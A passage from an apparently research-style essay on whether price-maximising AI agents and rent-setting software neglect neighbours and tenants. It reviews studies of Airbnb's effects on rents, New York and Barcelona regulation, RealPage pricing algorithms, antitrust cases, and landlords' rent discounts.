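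Agents may not behave this way by default. In Bansal and colleagues' market, most models contacted just a few of the businesses they found, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently messaged all of them.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments includes a neighbour who can be harmed by somebody else's deal. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) noted in February that there was still little experimental data on settings where one person's AI-assisted action changes what others stand to gain. So we don't know whether agents ignore harm to a neighbourhood more than owners do.

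A direct test could use the flat from the earlier examples. Some participants would be owners and others neighbours, with real payments scaled down from the rents. Each owner would first choose between a family and a visitor business herself, and then an agent would choose for her from the same bids. The neighbours would lose money whenever the visitors won. The experimenters could vary four things:

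| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Who chooses for the owner | A human letting agent; an AI agent; an AI adviser that leaves her the decision |
| The instruction | "Get the best price"; "let my flat"; the owner's own words |
| What the agent knows about the neighbours | Nothing; nothing unless it asks; the full €400 of harm |
| The gap between the bids | From €50 to €500 a month |

Under Hart and Zingales' formula, the gap between the bids at which each decision-maker switches to the visitors would show how much weight they give the neighbours. An agent that always takes the higher bid gives them a weight of zero. If owners' own choices imply a weight of 0.5 and their agents' choices imply 0.1, the agents don't reflect most of the owners' concern for the neighbours. If the owners' weight is also close to zero, the agents aren't the reason the neighbours' interests are neglected.

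Simply telling the agent to let the flat would probably be the most informative instruction, since an agent told to get the best price can hardly be blamed for doing so. The experimenters could also record whether the agent asks about the neighbours, or asks the owner what she wants, without being prompted. They should randomly vary applicants' ages and family situations too. An agent that considers who is applying could protect the community on the street, but it could also turn away young people for no good reason.

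To test the claim about communities, the experiment would need to cover whole streets. Ten owners could let flats one after another, with each accepted visitor doing more damage than the one before. Rejected visitors could apply next door. The researchers would compare total harm on streets where owners choose the visitors with total harm where agents choose. This would show whether one careful owner protects anyone or only moves the harm to another house.

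The street version would be expensive because it would need many owners. A standard calculation suggests that detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of owners who choose visitors takes about 385 owners in each group, if they decide independently. Owners on the same street would react to each other, so ten of them would provide less information than ten independent owners, and each group would have to be larger.

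Laboratory payments also can't reproduce the loss people feel when a friend downstairs moves away. A letting platform could study such effects more realistically by randomly giving hosts in some areas an agent that asks about the neighbours and hosts in other areas one that asks only about price. It could then compare noise complaints and the number of long-term residents who leave. The platform would need a way to get the neighbours' consent, since they would bear any harm from the experiment without having signed up to the platform.

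## Field studies of short-term lets, rents and displacement

Owners have been choosing between tenants and visitors for years, although nobody has run this experiment. Airbnb made it much easier to let an ordinary home to visitors, who usually pay more per night than a tenant would. Economists have measured what happened to rents and residents when many owners let to visitors for the higher return.

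### Separating Airbnb from gentrification

Listings tend to grow fastest in places that are becoming fashionable, where rents would have risen anyway. Across the United States, a 1% increase in Airbnb listings goes with a 0.1% increase in rents, but most of the rent increase has other causes.

Barron, Kung and Proserpio (2021), in *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents*, dealt with this by combining two measures: worldwide Google searches for Airbnb, which soared as people heard about the company, and the number of restaurants and hotels in each zip code in 2010. Worldwide searches have little to do with events in any particular zip code, but owners in touristy areas had more reason to list their homes once they knew about Airbnb. So if rents in touristy zip codes rose faster than rents elsewhere in the same city as searches increased, Airbnb is the likely cause.

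"The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents" found that a 1% increase in Airbnb listings raised rents by 0.018% and house prices by 0.026% in the median zip code, where owners live in 72% of the homes. Where owners lived in 56% of homes, rents rose by 0.024%. This makes sense if the effect comes from landlords switching from long-term tenants to visitors, since a homeowner who lets a spare room doesn't remove a home from the rental market. The number of homes available to long-term tenants fell, while the total number of homes didn't change.

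These percentages are small, but listings in the median zip code grew by 28% a year. At that rate, Airbnb added about $9 to the monthly rent each year, roughly a fifth of the actual increase, so after five years a tenant would be paying $45 a month more because of Airbnb.

House prices in touristy and less touristy areas moved together until about 2012, when interest in Airbnb took off. Among zip codes that never had any listings, the touristy ones showed no extra rise. Barron and colleagues can't entirely rule out that touristy areas gentrified for other reasons at the same time, but that gentrification would need to have started raising prices around 2012, and only in zip codes that had Airbnb listings.

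This problem arises in Barcelona, where an index of residents' income rose from 96 to 105 between 2012 and 2016 in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most listings, and from 98 to 103 in the average neighbourhood. In *Do short-term rental platforms affect housing markets?*, Garcia-López, Jofre-Monseny and colleagues (2020) therefore used several methods to study 221 small neighbourhoods of about 7,000 people each. They allowed each neighbourhood its own trend, ran a version of the Google-search method based on distance to tourist sights, and separately examined the area around the Sagrada Família, a major attraction outside the centre.

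Every method put the average effect on rents between 1% and 3%. The preferred estimate is a 1.9% rise for a neighbourhood with 54 active listings, about the average in 2016. In the busiest tenth of neighbourhoods, with around 200 listings each, rents rose by 7% and sale prices by 17%. Because the study compares neighbourhoods, it misses any increase that affects the whole city, such as when tenants priced out of the centre bid up rents in the suburbs.

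### What one tourist flat adds to the rent next door

The average rent in Barcelona was €735 a month in 2015, so a 1.9% increase is about €14 a month, or €168 a year. In the busiest neighbourhoods, where rents are above average, a 7% increase is at least €51 a month. The study used advertised rents, so sitting tenants would pay the increase only when they signed a new lease.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a single listed flat. The average neighbourhood has about 2,800 households, and tenants occupy about 30% of the city's homes, so it has roughly 850 tenant households. Once all their leases had turned over, these households would together pay about €11,900 a month more, or €220 a month for each of the 54 listings.

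An owner who switches one flat to short-term lets raises local tenants' rents by about €220 a month in total, or 26 cents per household. This increase is a pecuniary externality, since the tenants' landlords receive the money. No tenant would notice 26 cents a month, but 54 such lets add €168 a year to each household's rent.

The owner had a strong incentive to let to visitors, who paid an average of €71 a night. About ten nights a month brought in as much as a tenant's rent, before cleaning and other costs.

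### Who pays, and what happens to the shops

Tenants can also gain from Airbnb by hosting visitors themselves. Calder-Wang (2021), in *The Distributional Impact of the Sharing Economy*, modelled New York's housing market, including both these gains and higher rents, and estimated that the city's renters lost $2.4 billion overall. An earlier draft put the loss at $178 million a year, as reported in The Real Deal's *Airbnb costs New York City renters $178M a year* (2020). That is about $75 a year, or $6 a month, for each of the city's roughly 2.4 million rented homes.

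The effects on residents vary widely around the average. According to Garcia-López and colleagues' summary of this work, a small fraction of residents earn most of the hosting income, while rents rise across the city, even in areas with few listings. The increase is largest for well-educated, high-income renters, because they like the same homes and areas as tourists.

This complicates the gentrification story, because the people competing most directly with tourists for housing are often those whom poorer neighbours would call gentrifiers. But a smaller rent increase may be much harder on someone who was already struggling to pay.

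Rent data alone can't test Edelman's worry about local culture, and the best evidence on it comes from Amsterdam. In *Location Sorting and Endogenous Amenities*, Almagro and Domínguez-Iino (2025) used Dutch data on individual households to model where people choose to live. In the model, a neighbourhood's businesses adapt to whoever is there. As tourists move in, shops and services change to suit them, and residents who preferred the old ones have another reason to leave.

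Rents rise for everyone, but the new businesses partly compensate younger residents, whose tastes are closest to tourists'. Older residents pay more to live near shops they like less. Their loss as customers is a direct externality. But neighbours disagree about whether their street has got worse, so an owner who told her agent to protect the local culture would have to specify which residents' culture she meant.

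Tourism can also push up housing prices by bringing in jobs and business, even if no homes are converted to short-term lets. *A Game of Throngs* (2026) estimates that a tourism boom raised average local sale prices by about 31% between 2017 and 2025, with most of the increase during and after the pandemic. Some of what residents blame on short-term lets may therefore be due to the number of visitors, regardless of where they stay.

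### New York's Local Law 18

If short-term lets raise rents, restricting them ought to lower rents. The most drastic test began in September 2023, when New York started enforcing Local Law 18. According to Skift's *Banned in NYC* (2024), hosts must register to let for fewer than 30 days. They may take only two guests at a time, must be present during the stay and can't have locks on internal doors.

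New York City's short-term rental market shrank sharply after the 2023 crackdown. CRE Daily's *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown* compares roughly 23,000 listings before enforcement with 3,500 registered hosts in June 2026. Other counts of the earlier listings range from 13,000 to 38,000, but even the lowest implies a steep fall.

Rents in New York kept rising under the short-term rental law. Airbnb's *NYC sees record rents, hotel rates as short-term rental law continues* treats this as proof that the law failed, but rents might have risen even faster without it. Datastream's *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, a blog analysis from summer 2026, estimates that the law saves a typical renter about $52 a year, with a range from $175 saved to $71 lost.

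A large effect was unlikely. If all of the roughly 19,500 missing listings had become ordinary rented homes, they would have added about 0.8% to the city's rental stock. Barron and colleagues' figures imply that rents fall by about 2.5% for each 1% added to the stock, so rents would have fallen by at most about 2%. The top of Datastream's range, $175 a year, is about 0.4% of a year's rent at the $3,800 a month that landlords were asking in August 2025.

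One reason for the shortfall is that many of the homes never returned to the long-term rental market. Moneywise, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some owners switched to stays of 30 days or more, and others kept the homes for their own use. Skift interviewed a Brooklyn owner, identified as Malaika, who had let her downstairs flat on Airbnb because she feared getting a tenant she couldn't evict. After the law took effect, she offered the flat for longer stays, but it often sits empty and no family has made it their home. She has lost about $2,400 a month, nearly 30% of her income.

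Boing Boing's *NYC hotels pocket billions after helping push through Airbnb ban* (2025) describes a study in the European Journal of Political Economy, which found that the law raised hotel prices by up to $19 a night and brought the industry an extra $2.9 billion in 18 months. If every renting household saved $52 a year, tenants would save about $184 million over the same period. If both estimates are right, hotels gained roughly 16 times as much as tenants saved.

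A city council may not mind that, since the visitors who pay the hotel bills don't vote there. The law had other aims, including sparing residents from strangers and parties in their buildings, and these rent estimates don't measure whether residents are disturbed less.

Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, recently proposed that New Yorkers should be able to let their main homes to visitors, with Airbnb collecting hotel taxes for the city. *Ο Μαμντάνι απέρριψε αίτημα της Airbnb για χαλάρωση περιορισμών* (Τα Νέα, 2026) reported on 2 December that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration had refused to loosen the law on such lets. *Homes, Not Hotels* (Stein, Mironova and colleagues, 2025) had argued that letting hosts rent out their homes while they are away would raise rents and the price of one- and two-family houses. This is plausible, because a house that can earn money from visitors is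 worth more to a buyer, but the claim comes from an advocacy report.

### Canada and Barcelona

Canadian cities seem to have had more success. Many allow short-term lets only in the host's principal residence, a rule they introduced at different times. Wachsmuth and St-Hilaire (2024), in *Supply, demand, or stickiness?*, compared cities that already had the rule with cities that did not yet have it, and concluded that the rule lowered rents.

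A report led by Wachsmuth estimated that municipal restrictions on short-term rentals in British Columbia had cut rents by 5.7%, and that the average renter in Vancouver was paying 147 Canadian dollars a month less than they would have without the rule (CTV News, *B.C. short-term rental restrictions reducing rents, saving tenants millions*).

This is far more than anyone has found in New York. By Barron and colleagues' ratio, a 5.7% fall would require owners to return homes equal to about 2.3% of the rental stock. That could happen in a place with many whole homes on Airbnb and owners willing to take tenants. It's also possible that cities which adopted the rule differed in other ways that held rents down. The estimates are hard to compare directly, but in monthly terms they look like this:

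| Place | What changed | Estimated effect on one tenant's monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| United States, median zip code | One year's growth in listings | $9 higher |
| Barcelona, average neighbourhood | 54 listings | €14 higher |
| Barcelona, busiest tenth | About 200 listings | At least €51 higher |
| New York | Local Law 18 | About $4 lower (from $15 lower to $6 higher) |
| Vancouver | Principal-residence rule | 147 Canadian dollars lower |

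Barcelona plans to go further than any of these places. In 2024 its mayor, Jaume Collboni, announced that the city would stop renewing the licences of its roughly 10,000 tourist flats, so that none would remain after November 2028. Earlier restrictions had already curbed listings, which stopped growing in 2016 when the city stepped up inspections.

Airbnb argues, in a piece carried by Hospitality Net, that rents in Barcelona have risen by 70% since restrictions on short-term lets began. As in New York, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the restrictions from other causes. Airbnb cites one of these in the same piece, which is that Spain gained three households in 2023 for every home it built.

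If removing the flats reversed the rent increases that Garcia-López and colleagues estimated, rents would fall by about 2% in the average neighbourhood and 7% in the busiest, where tenants would notice the difference. But this assumes that owners would then let the flats to residents, and New York's experience suggests that many will look for other uses.

### Whether residents have to leave

There is less evidence on displacement than on rents. Garcia-López and colleagues found that more listings reduced the number of resident households in a neighbourhood. In the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most short-term letting, the average population fell by 3% between 2012 and 2016, from 7,750 to 7,514, while the average across all neighbourhoods hardly changed.

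A count of households doesn't show whether those that left were displaced. The count falls by one if a landlord displaces a family by refusing to renew its lease so that he can let to tourists. It also falls by one if the family leaves for a new job, without being displaced, and the landlord then lets to tourists instead of to another family.

To find out which is more common, researchers have to follow individual people. Quentin Brummet and Davin Reed did this for gentrifying areas in 2019, using linked US census records. They found that gentrification made the original residents only modestly more likely to leave, and that the neighbourhoods changed mainly because different people moved in. The original residents who left were not observably worse off. Many others stayed and benefited from lower poverty around them and, if they owned their homes, from higher house prices.

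A street can become richer without its poorer residents being forced out. People in cities move often, so a neighbourhood's population can change completely in a couple of decades through ordinary moves.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying findings on gentrification to short-term lets. First, a richer tenant who moves into a gentrifying area becomes a neighbour, whereas a flat let to visitors has no permanent resident. Poorer residents could therefore lose friends and useful shops without getting the better services that richer neighbours might bring. Second, tenants who stay get no share of the rise in house prices.

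Census records also leave out much of what people mean when they say a community has broken up. Someone who moves to an equally good flat across the city may look no worse off in them, even if she used to see her mother every day and now sees her once a week.

The evidence that short-term lets raise rents is considerably stronger than the evidence that they force many people out. But the claim about communities doesn't depend on mass evictions, because a street gradually loses its residents if each departing family's flat goes to visitors, even when every family leaves by choice.

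### Owners who chose for themselves

These studies all measure the effects of owners letting for the highest return, but none compares owners who chose for themselves with owners who left the choice to software. Some hosts used automated nightly pricing, but a person generally decided whether to let the home to visitors.

Many hosts were running businesses. In Barcelona, more than 75% of listings were commercial by Garcia-López and colleagues' definition, which covers hosts with several listings and whole flats that visitors use regularly. In New York, homeowners make up 76% of registered hosts, but according to World Journal's *紐約合法短租 首破3500戶*, about two thirds of summonses for breaking the rules went to companies. A company with fifty flats probably considered little that a price-maximising agent would ignore.

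Owners who did not switch to short-term lets matter more for predicting what agents would do than those who did. An owner in Barcelona could earn a month's rent from ten nights of letting to visitors, yet listings equalled only about 7% of the city's rented homes. Garcia-López and colleagues explain this with a model in which each owner needs a different amount of extra income to make up for the drawbacks of letting to visitors, including legal risk and the work of running the business. An owner switches only if she would earn more than that amount.

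Some of that cost is the work of answering messages at midnight and arranging cleaners, and some may be reluctance to impose short-term visitors on the neighbours. The data can't separate the two. An agent acting for the owner could reduce the work, but if its only instruction was to get the best price, it would ignore her reluctance. Suppose an owner would earn €500 a month more from visitors than from her tenant, but values the time it would take her at €600, so she keeps the tenant. If an agent does most of the work for €100, she has a reason to switch, even though she cares about the street as much as before.

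By the rough calculation above, each owner who switched in this way would add about €220 a month to local tenants' combined rent. Agents could therefore harm tenants just by making short-term letting easier, as Airbnb did. New York's rule that the host must be present would limit this, since software can answer guests' questions but can't stay in the home in the host's place.

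## Field studies of software that sets rents and nightly prices

Most hosts decided for themselves whether to let to visitors, but for about twenty years large American landlords have been handing a narrower decision, how much rent to ask, to pricing software. This software is the closest thing in wide use to a price-maximising agent. Studies of it can show what happens when a program with one aim sets prices that people used to set, but not whether an agent would let to the oligarch, because the software doesn't choose tenants.

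The best-known product is YieldStar, from the Texas company RealPage, which later renamed it AI Revenue Management. RealPage bought its main rival, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates that landlords use one of the two products for about 4.2 million homes, roughly a tenth of those rented in US cities.

### How the software set a rent

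ProPublica described the process in a 2022 investigation:

1. RealPage collected data from its clients' leases. This gave it the rents that tenants actually paid, many of which were private, as well as the rents that landlords advertised.
2. The software estimated how demand for each kind of flat would respond to a change in price. It took account of the number of bedrooms, how many flats in the building would soon become vacant, and what competing buildings nearby were charging. Managers could adjust the settings, for example to keep the building fuller.
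3. Each day, it recommended rents for the vacant flats.
4. The building's manager accepted the recommendation or challenged it.

Former RealPage employees said managers adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. One former executive, Ryan Kimura, said that staff usually pushed back on 10% to 20%, and that anyone who approved everything was pressing a button blindfolded. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) cites the Justice Department's allegations that RealPage pressed clients to turn on automatic acceptance, and that managers who rejected a rent had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan.

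Staff sometimes persuaded landlords to moderate the software's recommended rent increases. Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, told ProPublica that YieldStar recommended such steep increases that leasing slowed drastically. After she and her colleagues asked for a review, the landlord raised rents more gradually.

### Taking the leasing staff out of pricing

Jeffrey Roper, whom RealPage hired in 2004 to improve YieldStar, told ProPublica that leasing agents were often peers of their renters and sometimes hesitated to raise rents. "We said there's way too much empathy going on here," he recalled, giving this as one reason for moving pricing off-site. Roper wanted to remove the kind of context that Edelman worries agents will lose.

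The leasing staff felt this empathy, but the owners may not have shared it. To an owner, an agent who undercharges a tenant she likes is giving away the owner's money. The human agents studied by Köbis and colleagues also had scruples that their principals hadn't asked for. RealPage's clients had such people in their leasing offices and bought software that overrode their pricing decisions.

Some of the low rents that looked like empathy from staff may have come from misjudging what tenants would pay. Camden Property Trust, a large landlord, tried an early version of the software on townhouses in Houston while the street behind them was closed for construction of a grocery store. Staff wanted to lower the rent because of the nuisance. The software recommended raising it, and the homes let for significantly more than staff had expected.

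Staff also hated leaving flats empty. In 2017 RealPage's chief executive, Steve Winn, told investors about a client with more than 40,000 homes that had aimed to keep 97% or 98% of them occupied. With YieldStar, the client had 95% occupied and took in 3% to 4% more revenue. Because fewer tenants were paying, average rents must have risen by 5% to 7% if nothing else changed.

A landlord acting alone might leave flats empty, though critics see the empty flats as a sign that landlords were restricting supply together. PYMNTS published an explanation based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, which is that letting a flat now means giving up the chance of a higher rent if demand turns out to be strong. For example, a landlord might be able to let a flat for $1,500 a month today, or wait a month for an even chance of getting $1,800 instead of $1,500. Over the next year, letting now would bring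 in $18,000 and waiting would bring in $18,150 on average.

### Faster prices or coordinated prices

Calder-Wang and Kim studied 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software, and when. They then compared buildings that adopted the software with similar buildings in the same area and rent bracket that never did.

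In 2009, during the recession, rent-setting software lowered the rents charged by landlords who used it by about 3.8%. In 2015, during the recovery, it raised their rents by 2.7% and cut occupancy by 0.7 percentage points. Although the software was designed to maximise revenue, it benefited tenants during the recession, when landlords without it were slow to notice that demand had fallen and kept charging too much.

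The 2015 result has two possible explanations. The software may have responded faster to rising demand, or it may have recommended the rents that would earn the most for all its users together, as if they were one big landlord. Calder-Wang and Kim looked for places where the two explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | If the software responds faster | If it coordinates landlords | Result |
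|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters and others in a recession | Adopters charge less | Adopters charge the same or more | Adopters charged less |
| Adopters and others in a recovery | Adopters charge more and have more empty flats | The same | Adopters charged more and had more empty flats |
| Adopters in areas where more neighbours use the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower | Rents were higher and occupancy was lower |

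The recession result is good evidence of a faster response, but it doesn't rule out some coordination. The last row is more suggestive of coordination. Going from a census tract where almost nobody uses YieldStar to one where everybody does raises a YieldStar building's rent by about 4% and lowers its occupancy by four percentage points, and the figures for LRO are larger. The rival product's share of the same tract made no clear difference.

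Higher running costs in those tracts could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also modelled how renters in ten cities choose between homes. When one building raises its rent by 1%, demand for it typically falls by about 3%. When all the buildings in the data raise rents together, demand falls by only 1.3%, because tenants have fewer alternatives. Landlords who set rents jointly would therefore charge more.

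From this they calculated two markups for each building, one that would maximise its owner's profit and one that would maximise the joint profit of everybody using the same software. Subtracting each from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's costs. The correct estimate shouldn't vary with things that affect competition but not costs, such as how similar the rival buildings are.

Until 2017, for both YieldStar and LRO, a model in which users of the same product maximised their joint profit fitted the data better than a model of ordinary competition. The test found no clear coordination between users of the two products. Once RealPage owned both, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all the users from ordinary competition, perhaps because RealPage kept the two systems separate.

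Landlords charged what we would expect if they were coordinating, but we don't know how this came about. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the algorithms, suggest that the software might have been programmed to maximise joint profit, or that it might have ignored how rivals respond, which can raise prices by accident. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, add that pooled data can change rents without any collusion, and are developing a way to distinguish the effects of shared data from those of collusion.

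### What coordination cost tenants

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the extra markup was about $25 a month per home in 2019, or 1.4% of the average rent in their ten cities. Across 4.2 million homes, that is $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives a total of $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figures. If RealPage had coordinated the users of both products, the markup would have been $53 a month.

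The Council of Economic Advisers estimated a much higher cost of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The Council assumed that coordination was happening and calculated its cost. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses two estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. A 1% rent increase would reduce demand by 4.79% if one building raised its rent alone, and by 1.93% if every building did. The Council then interpolated linearly between these two figures, based on the share of homes using the software.

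A landlord's most profitable markup, as a share of rent, is one divided by this sensitivity. If a quarter of homes use the software, the sensitivity falls from 4.79 to about 4.08, and the markup rises from 21% to 25% of rent. This roughly matches the Council's 4%.

The smaller estimate is probably more accurate for 2019, because Calder-Wang and Kim modelled which buildings tenants would switch between. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol's work also gives a reason to expect a small number. When apartment buildings are nearly full, they can't take many of each other's tenants, so their owners gain little from agreeing not to compete. But both estimates leave out tenants in buildings without the software, whose landlords can charge more when competing landlords do.

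Coordination also does more than move money from tenants to landlords. If landlords together keep flats empty to hold rents up, some people miss out on homes they would have paid enough for, and nobody gains what they lose. The argument that price effects don't reduce efficiency doesn't apply here, because it depends on no seller being able to control prices.

### Lawsuits and new laws

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers. International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports about $222 million of this remains for renters, before administration costs. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and claims against RealPage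 and the remaining defendants continue.

The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the city. These are higher than Calder-Wang and Kim's 1.4%, but the court has not ruled on whether anyone was overcharged.

US law treats a straightforward agreement to fix prices as illegal whatever its effects. For less clear-cut arrangements, courts weigh the harm to competition against any benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that, earlier in the case, the court chose the second approach for the landlords' alleged conduct, partly because they hadn't fully delegated pricing to the algorithm. The court also noted that they had started using the software at different times and hadn't communicated directly with each other. Landlords whose agents set rents without asking anyone couldn't argue that they hadn't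 fully delegated pricing.

The Justice Department sued RealPage separately in August 2024. A judge approved their settlement in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* lists the main terms. RealPage can't use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. The models also can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

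The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) questioned why the settlement still let RealPage use some data from competing owners. In The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025), RealPage's lawyer argued that the private data had helped lower rents, because tenants typically pay less than landlords advertise.

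The federal settlement has not ended the states' cases. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that North Carolina is still pursuing RealPage. In June 2026 the Blackstone subsidiary LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The landlord Greystar had already agreed to pay nine states the same amount.

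Several states have also passed laws on pricing software, mostly aimed at the use of competitors' data. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes California's law, which took effect in January 2026. The law bans shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data when they form part of an anticompetitive agreement. It also bans coercing anyone into adopting a recommended price. Connecticut bars certain rent-setting software. New Jersey's ban on paying for services that coordinate rents takes effect in July 2027.

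New York went further by making it illegal for landlords to knowingly or recklessly follow recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) reports that on 29 September a federal court blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing this provision. The court thought the provision probably restricted free speech too broadly, since it would cover a consultant who analysed only public rents. The attorney general has asked the court to reconsider.

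Philadelphia and Seattle have passed their own ordinances. The Los Angeles city council voted unanimously in November 2026 to have staff report on ways to regulate rent-setting algorithms and landlords' other AI tools, according to *LA City Looks to Regulate Rent-Setting Technology* (2026).

None of this would stop a California landlord from using software that relies on her own records to set the highest rent each new tenant will pay.

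### Why Airbnb's software lowered prices

Airbnb launched a tool called Smart Pricing in 2015. If a host turns it on, the nightly price goes up and down with demand for similar listings. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, studied what happened when hosts adopted it. According to ShortTermRentalz, they followed more than 9,000 properties in seven US cities from July 2015 to August 2017, and hosts turned the tool on for 2,118 of them.

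Adopters' average nightly rate fell by 5.7%, but their average daily revenue rose by 8.6%, which implies that they sold about 15% more nights. Their earlier rates had been too high to maximise revenue. A host who holds out for a high price permanently loses the income from any night left empty, whereas a landlord who waits a month may get a better rent for a whole year.

Airbnb has its own reasons to favour lower prices. It launched the tool to secure more bookings, according to ShortTermRentalz, and it earns fees on those bookings without paying for cleaning. Hosts do pay for it, so their profits probably rose by less than their revenue.

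The neighbours didn't benefit from the lower prices. If visitors cause the same amount of nuisance each night, 15% more nights means 15% more nuisance, so an agent can do more harm to a street by lowering its prices.

The study was mainly about race. Before Smart Pricing, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. The Rotman School of Management, where Mehta works, reports that adopting the tool brought Black hosts an extra $13.92 a day and white hosts an extra $5.22. This narrowed the gap among adopters by $8.70, or about 71%. But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool, so the gap across all hosts grew.

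Airbnb's Smart Pricing algorithm did not use a host's race to set prices. In INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue*, Zhang says that Black and white hosts seem to face different demand, so a single formula may give both groups the wrong price. Including race could raise both groups' revenue, but US law forbids it.

### Renewals and hardship

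A rent increase is usually harder on an existing tenant than on an applicant, because a tenant who can't pay it has to move. Ric Campo, Camden's chief executive, told a trade publication that turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006, after the company adopted YieldStar. Revenue grew by 7.4%. He put the net effect of "driving revenue and pushing people out" at $10 million in income. When ProPublica reminded him of this comment, he said it sounded awful and didn't reflect how Camden sees its renters today.

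In a building with 100 flats, an increase of that size means 15 more households leaving each year. Campo gave no comparison with other landlords, and some tenants may have left to buy homes during the housing boom, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the software. The increase is still the most direct evidence here that automated pricing can break up a community, and a purely financial assessment would count the outcome as a success.

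ProPublica also compared two buildings in Seattle. At Fountain Court, whose owner had told investors it was adopting YieldStar, rents rose by 42% from 2012, compared with 33% for similar buildings downtown. One couple left the city after their rent rose by a third in one year, although noise and stolen packages also influenced them. Six blocks away, the Humphrey didn't use pricing software, and one tenant's rent rose by $50, or 3.9%. Its manager, Tami Drougas, thinks pricing software takes the humanity out of the work. She also said low turnover keeps her costs down, which gives her a financial reason to keep increases small. Two buildings are too few to show which approach is more profitable.

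The software's inputs, as ProPublica describes them, do not include the tenant's circumstances, so a tenant who has lost her job has to tell someone who can override the recommended rent. Usually this has meant the leasing staff, but AI leasing agents are starting to take over that conversation. An AI agent could make it easier to get an exception if it forwarded every request for help at any hour, but asking would be pointless if the landlord had set it up only to quote the day's rent.

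### How much is coordination and how much is lost context

A rough calculation from Calder-Wang and Kim's figures suggests that the software raised adopters' rents by 2.7% in 2015, or about $45 a month on an average rent of $1,723. Coordination accounts for about $23 of this, and the other $22 would come from each landlord charging closer to the rent that suited her best. The split is approximate because the two estimates cover different sets of cities.

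Lost empathy can explain only part of the $22. Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how far landlords without the software were from their most profitable markup. Their markups were about 49% too high from 2009 to 2011 and about 21% too low from 2012 to 2015. Being slow to react explains both periods better than kindness does. Kindness might explain the low markups, but kind landlords would have cut rents quickly in the earlier period, when their tenants were losing their jobs.

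Coordination probably raised rents more than lost empathy did, but lost empathy seems to explain more of Camden's turnover. In 2006, only about 2% of the homes in Calder-Wang and Kim's data had pricing software, so Camden had hardly anyone to coordinate with. Its tenants left because of what Camden did on its own, and a ban on sharing competitors' data would not have helped them.

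## Audits, surveys and cases on what owners weigh besides price

The claim that agents drop their owners' scruples depends on owners having some, and it would be much less appealing if owners turned down the highest bidder mainly out of prejudice. Evidence from rents, evictions, house sales and tests with fictitious guests suggests that people do weigh things besides price, and that some of their reasons are prejudiced.

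### Landlords who charge less than they could

Glitz, Monras and Wiegand (2025), in *The Incumbents' Cost of Living Advantage*, compared what German tenants paid with advertised rents for similar homes in the same area. New tenants paid roughly the market rent. For tenants who had stayed 15 years, the market rent was about 31% above what they paid.

Rent control explains part of this gap. Glitz and colleagues calculated what each landlord could have charged by raising the rent as far and as often as the law allowed, and attributed about 57% of the gap to the law. Landlords could have charged the other 43% but didn't. That unclaimed rent equals roughly 12% of the tenant's actual rent, or about €180 a month for a tenant paying €1,500. This is close to the €200 that the less generous owner in the earlier example would give up to have residents in her flat.

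Some of this is probably self-interest. A landlord who knows that a tenant pays on time may accept less rent to avoid the risk of a stranger, and one empty month costs 8% of a year's income. A price-maximising agent that planned ahead would do the same. Other landlords may not know what the law allows, or may never get round to asking for more. After 15 years, the gap was about 48% in counties where market rents had risen fast and 12% where they had risen slowly, as we would expect if many landlords leave the rent alone. An agent that reviewed the rent every month would end that kind of discount without overriding a decision by the owner.

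The discount isn't universal either. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of the length of residency discount* found no significant rent reduction for tenants who stayed, in data on 75,000 American homes from 1974 to 1977.

Where landlords give existing tenants a discount, newcomers may end up slightly worse off. Tenants with low rents move less, and Glitz and colleagues estimate that the discount accounts for about 11% of the decline in mobility over the first 15 years of a tenancy, and up to 27% in fast-growing places. In their model, this leaves fewer homes for newcomers, who pay more as a result.

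### Personal landlords and companies

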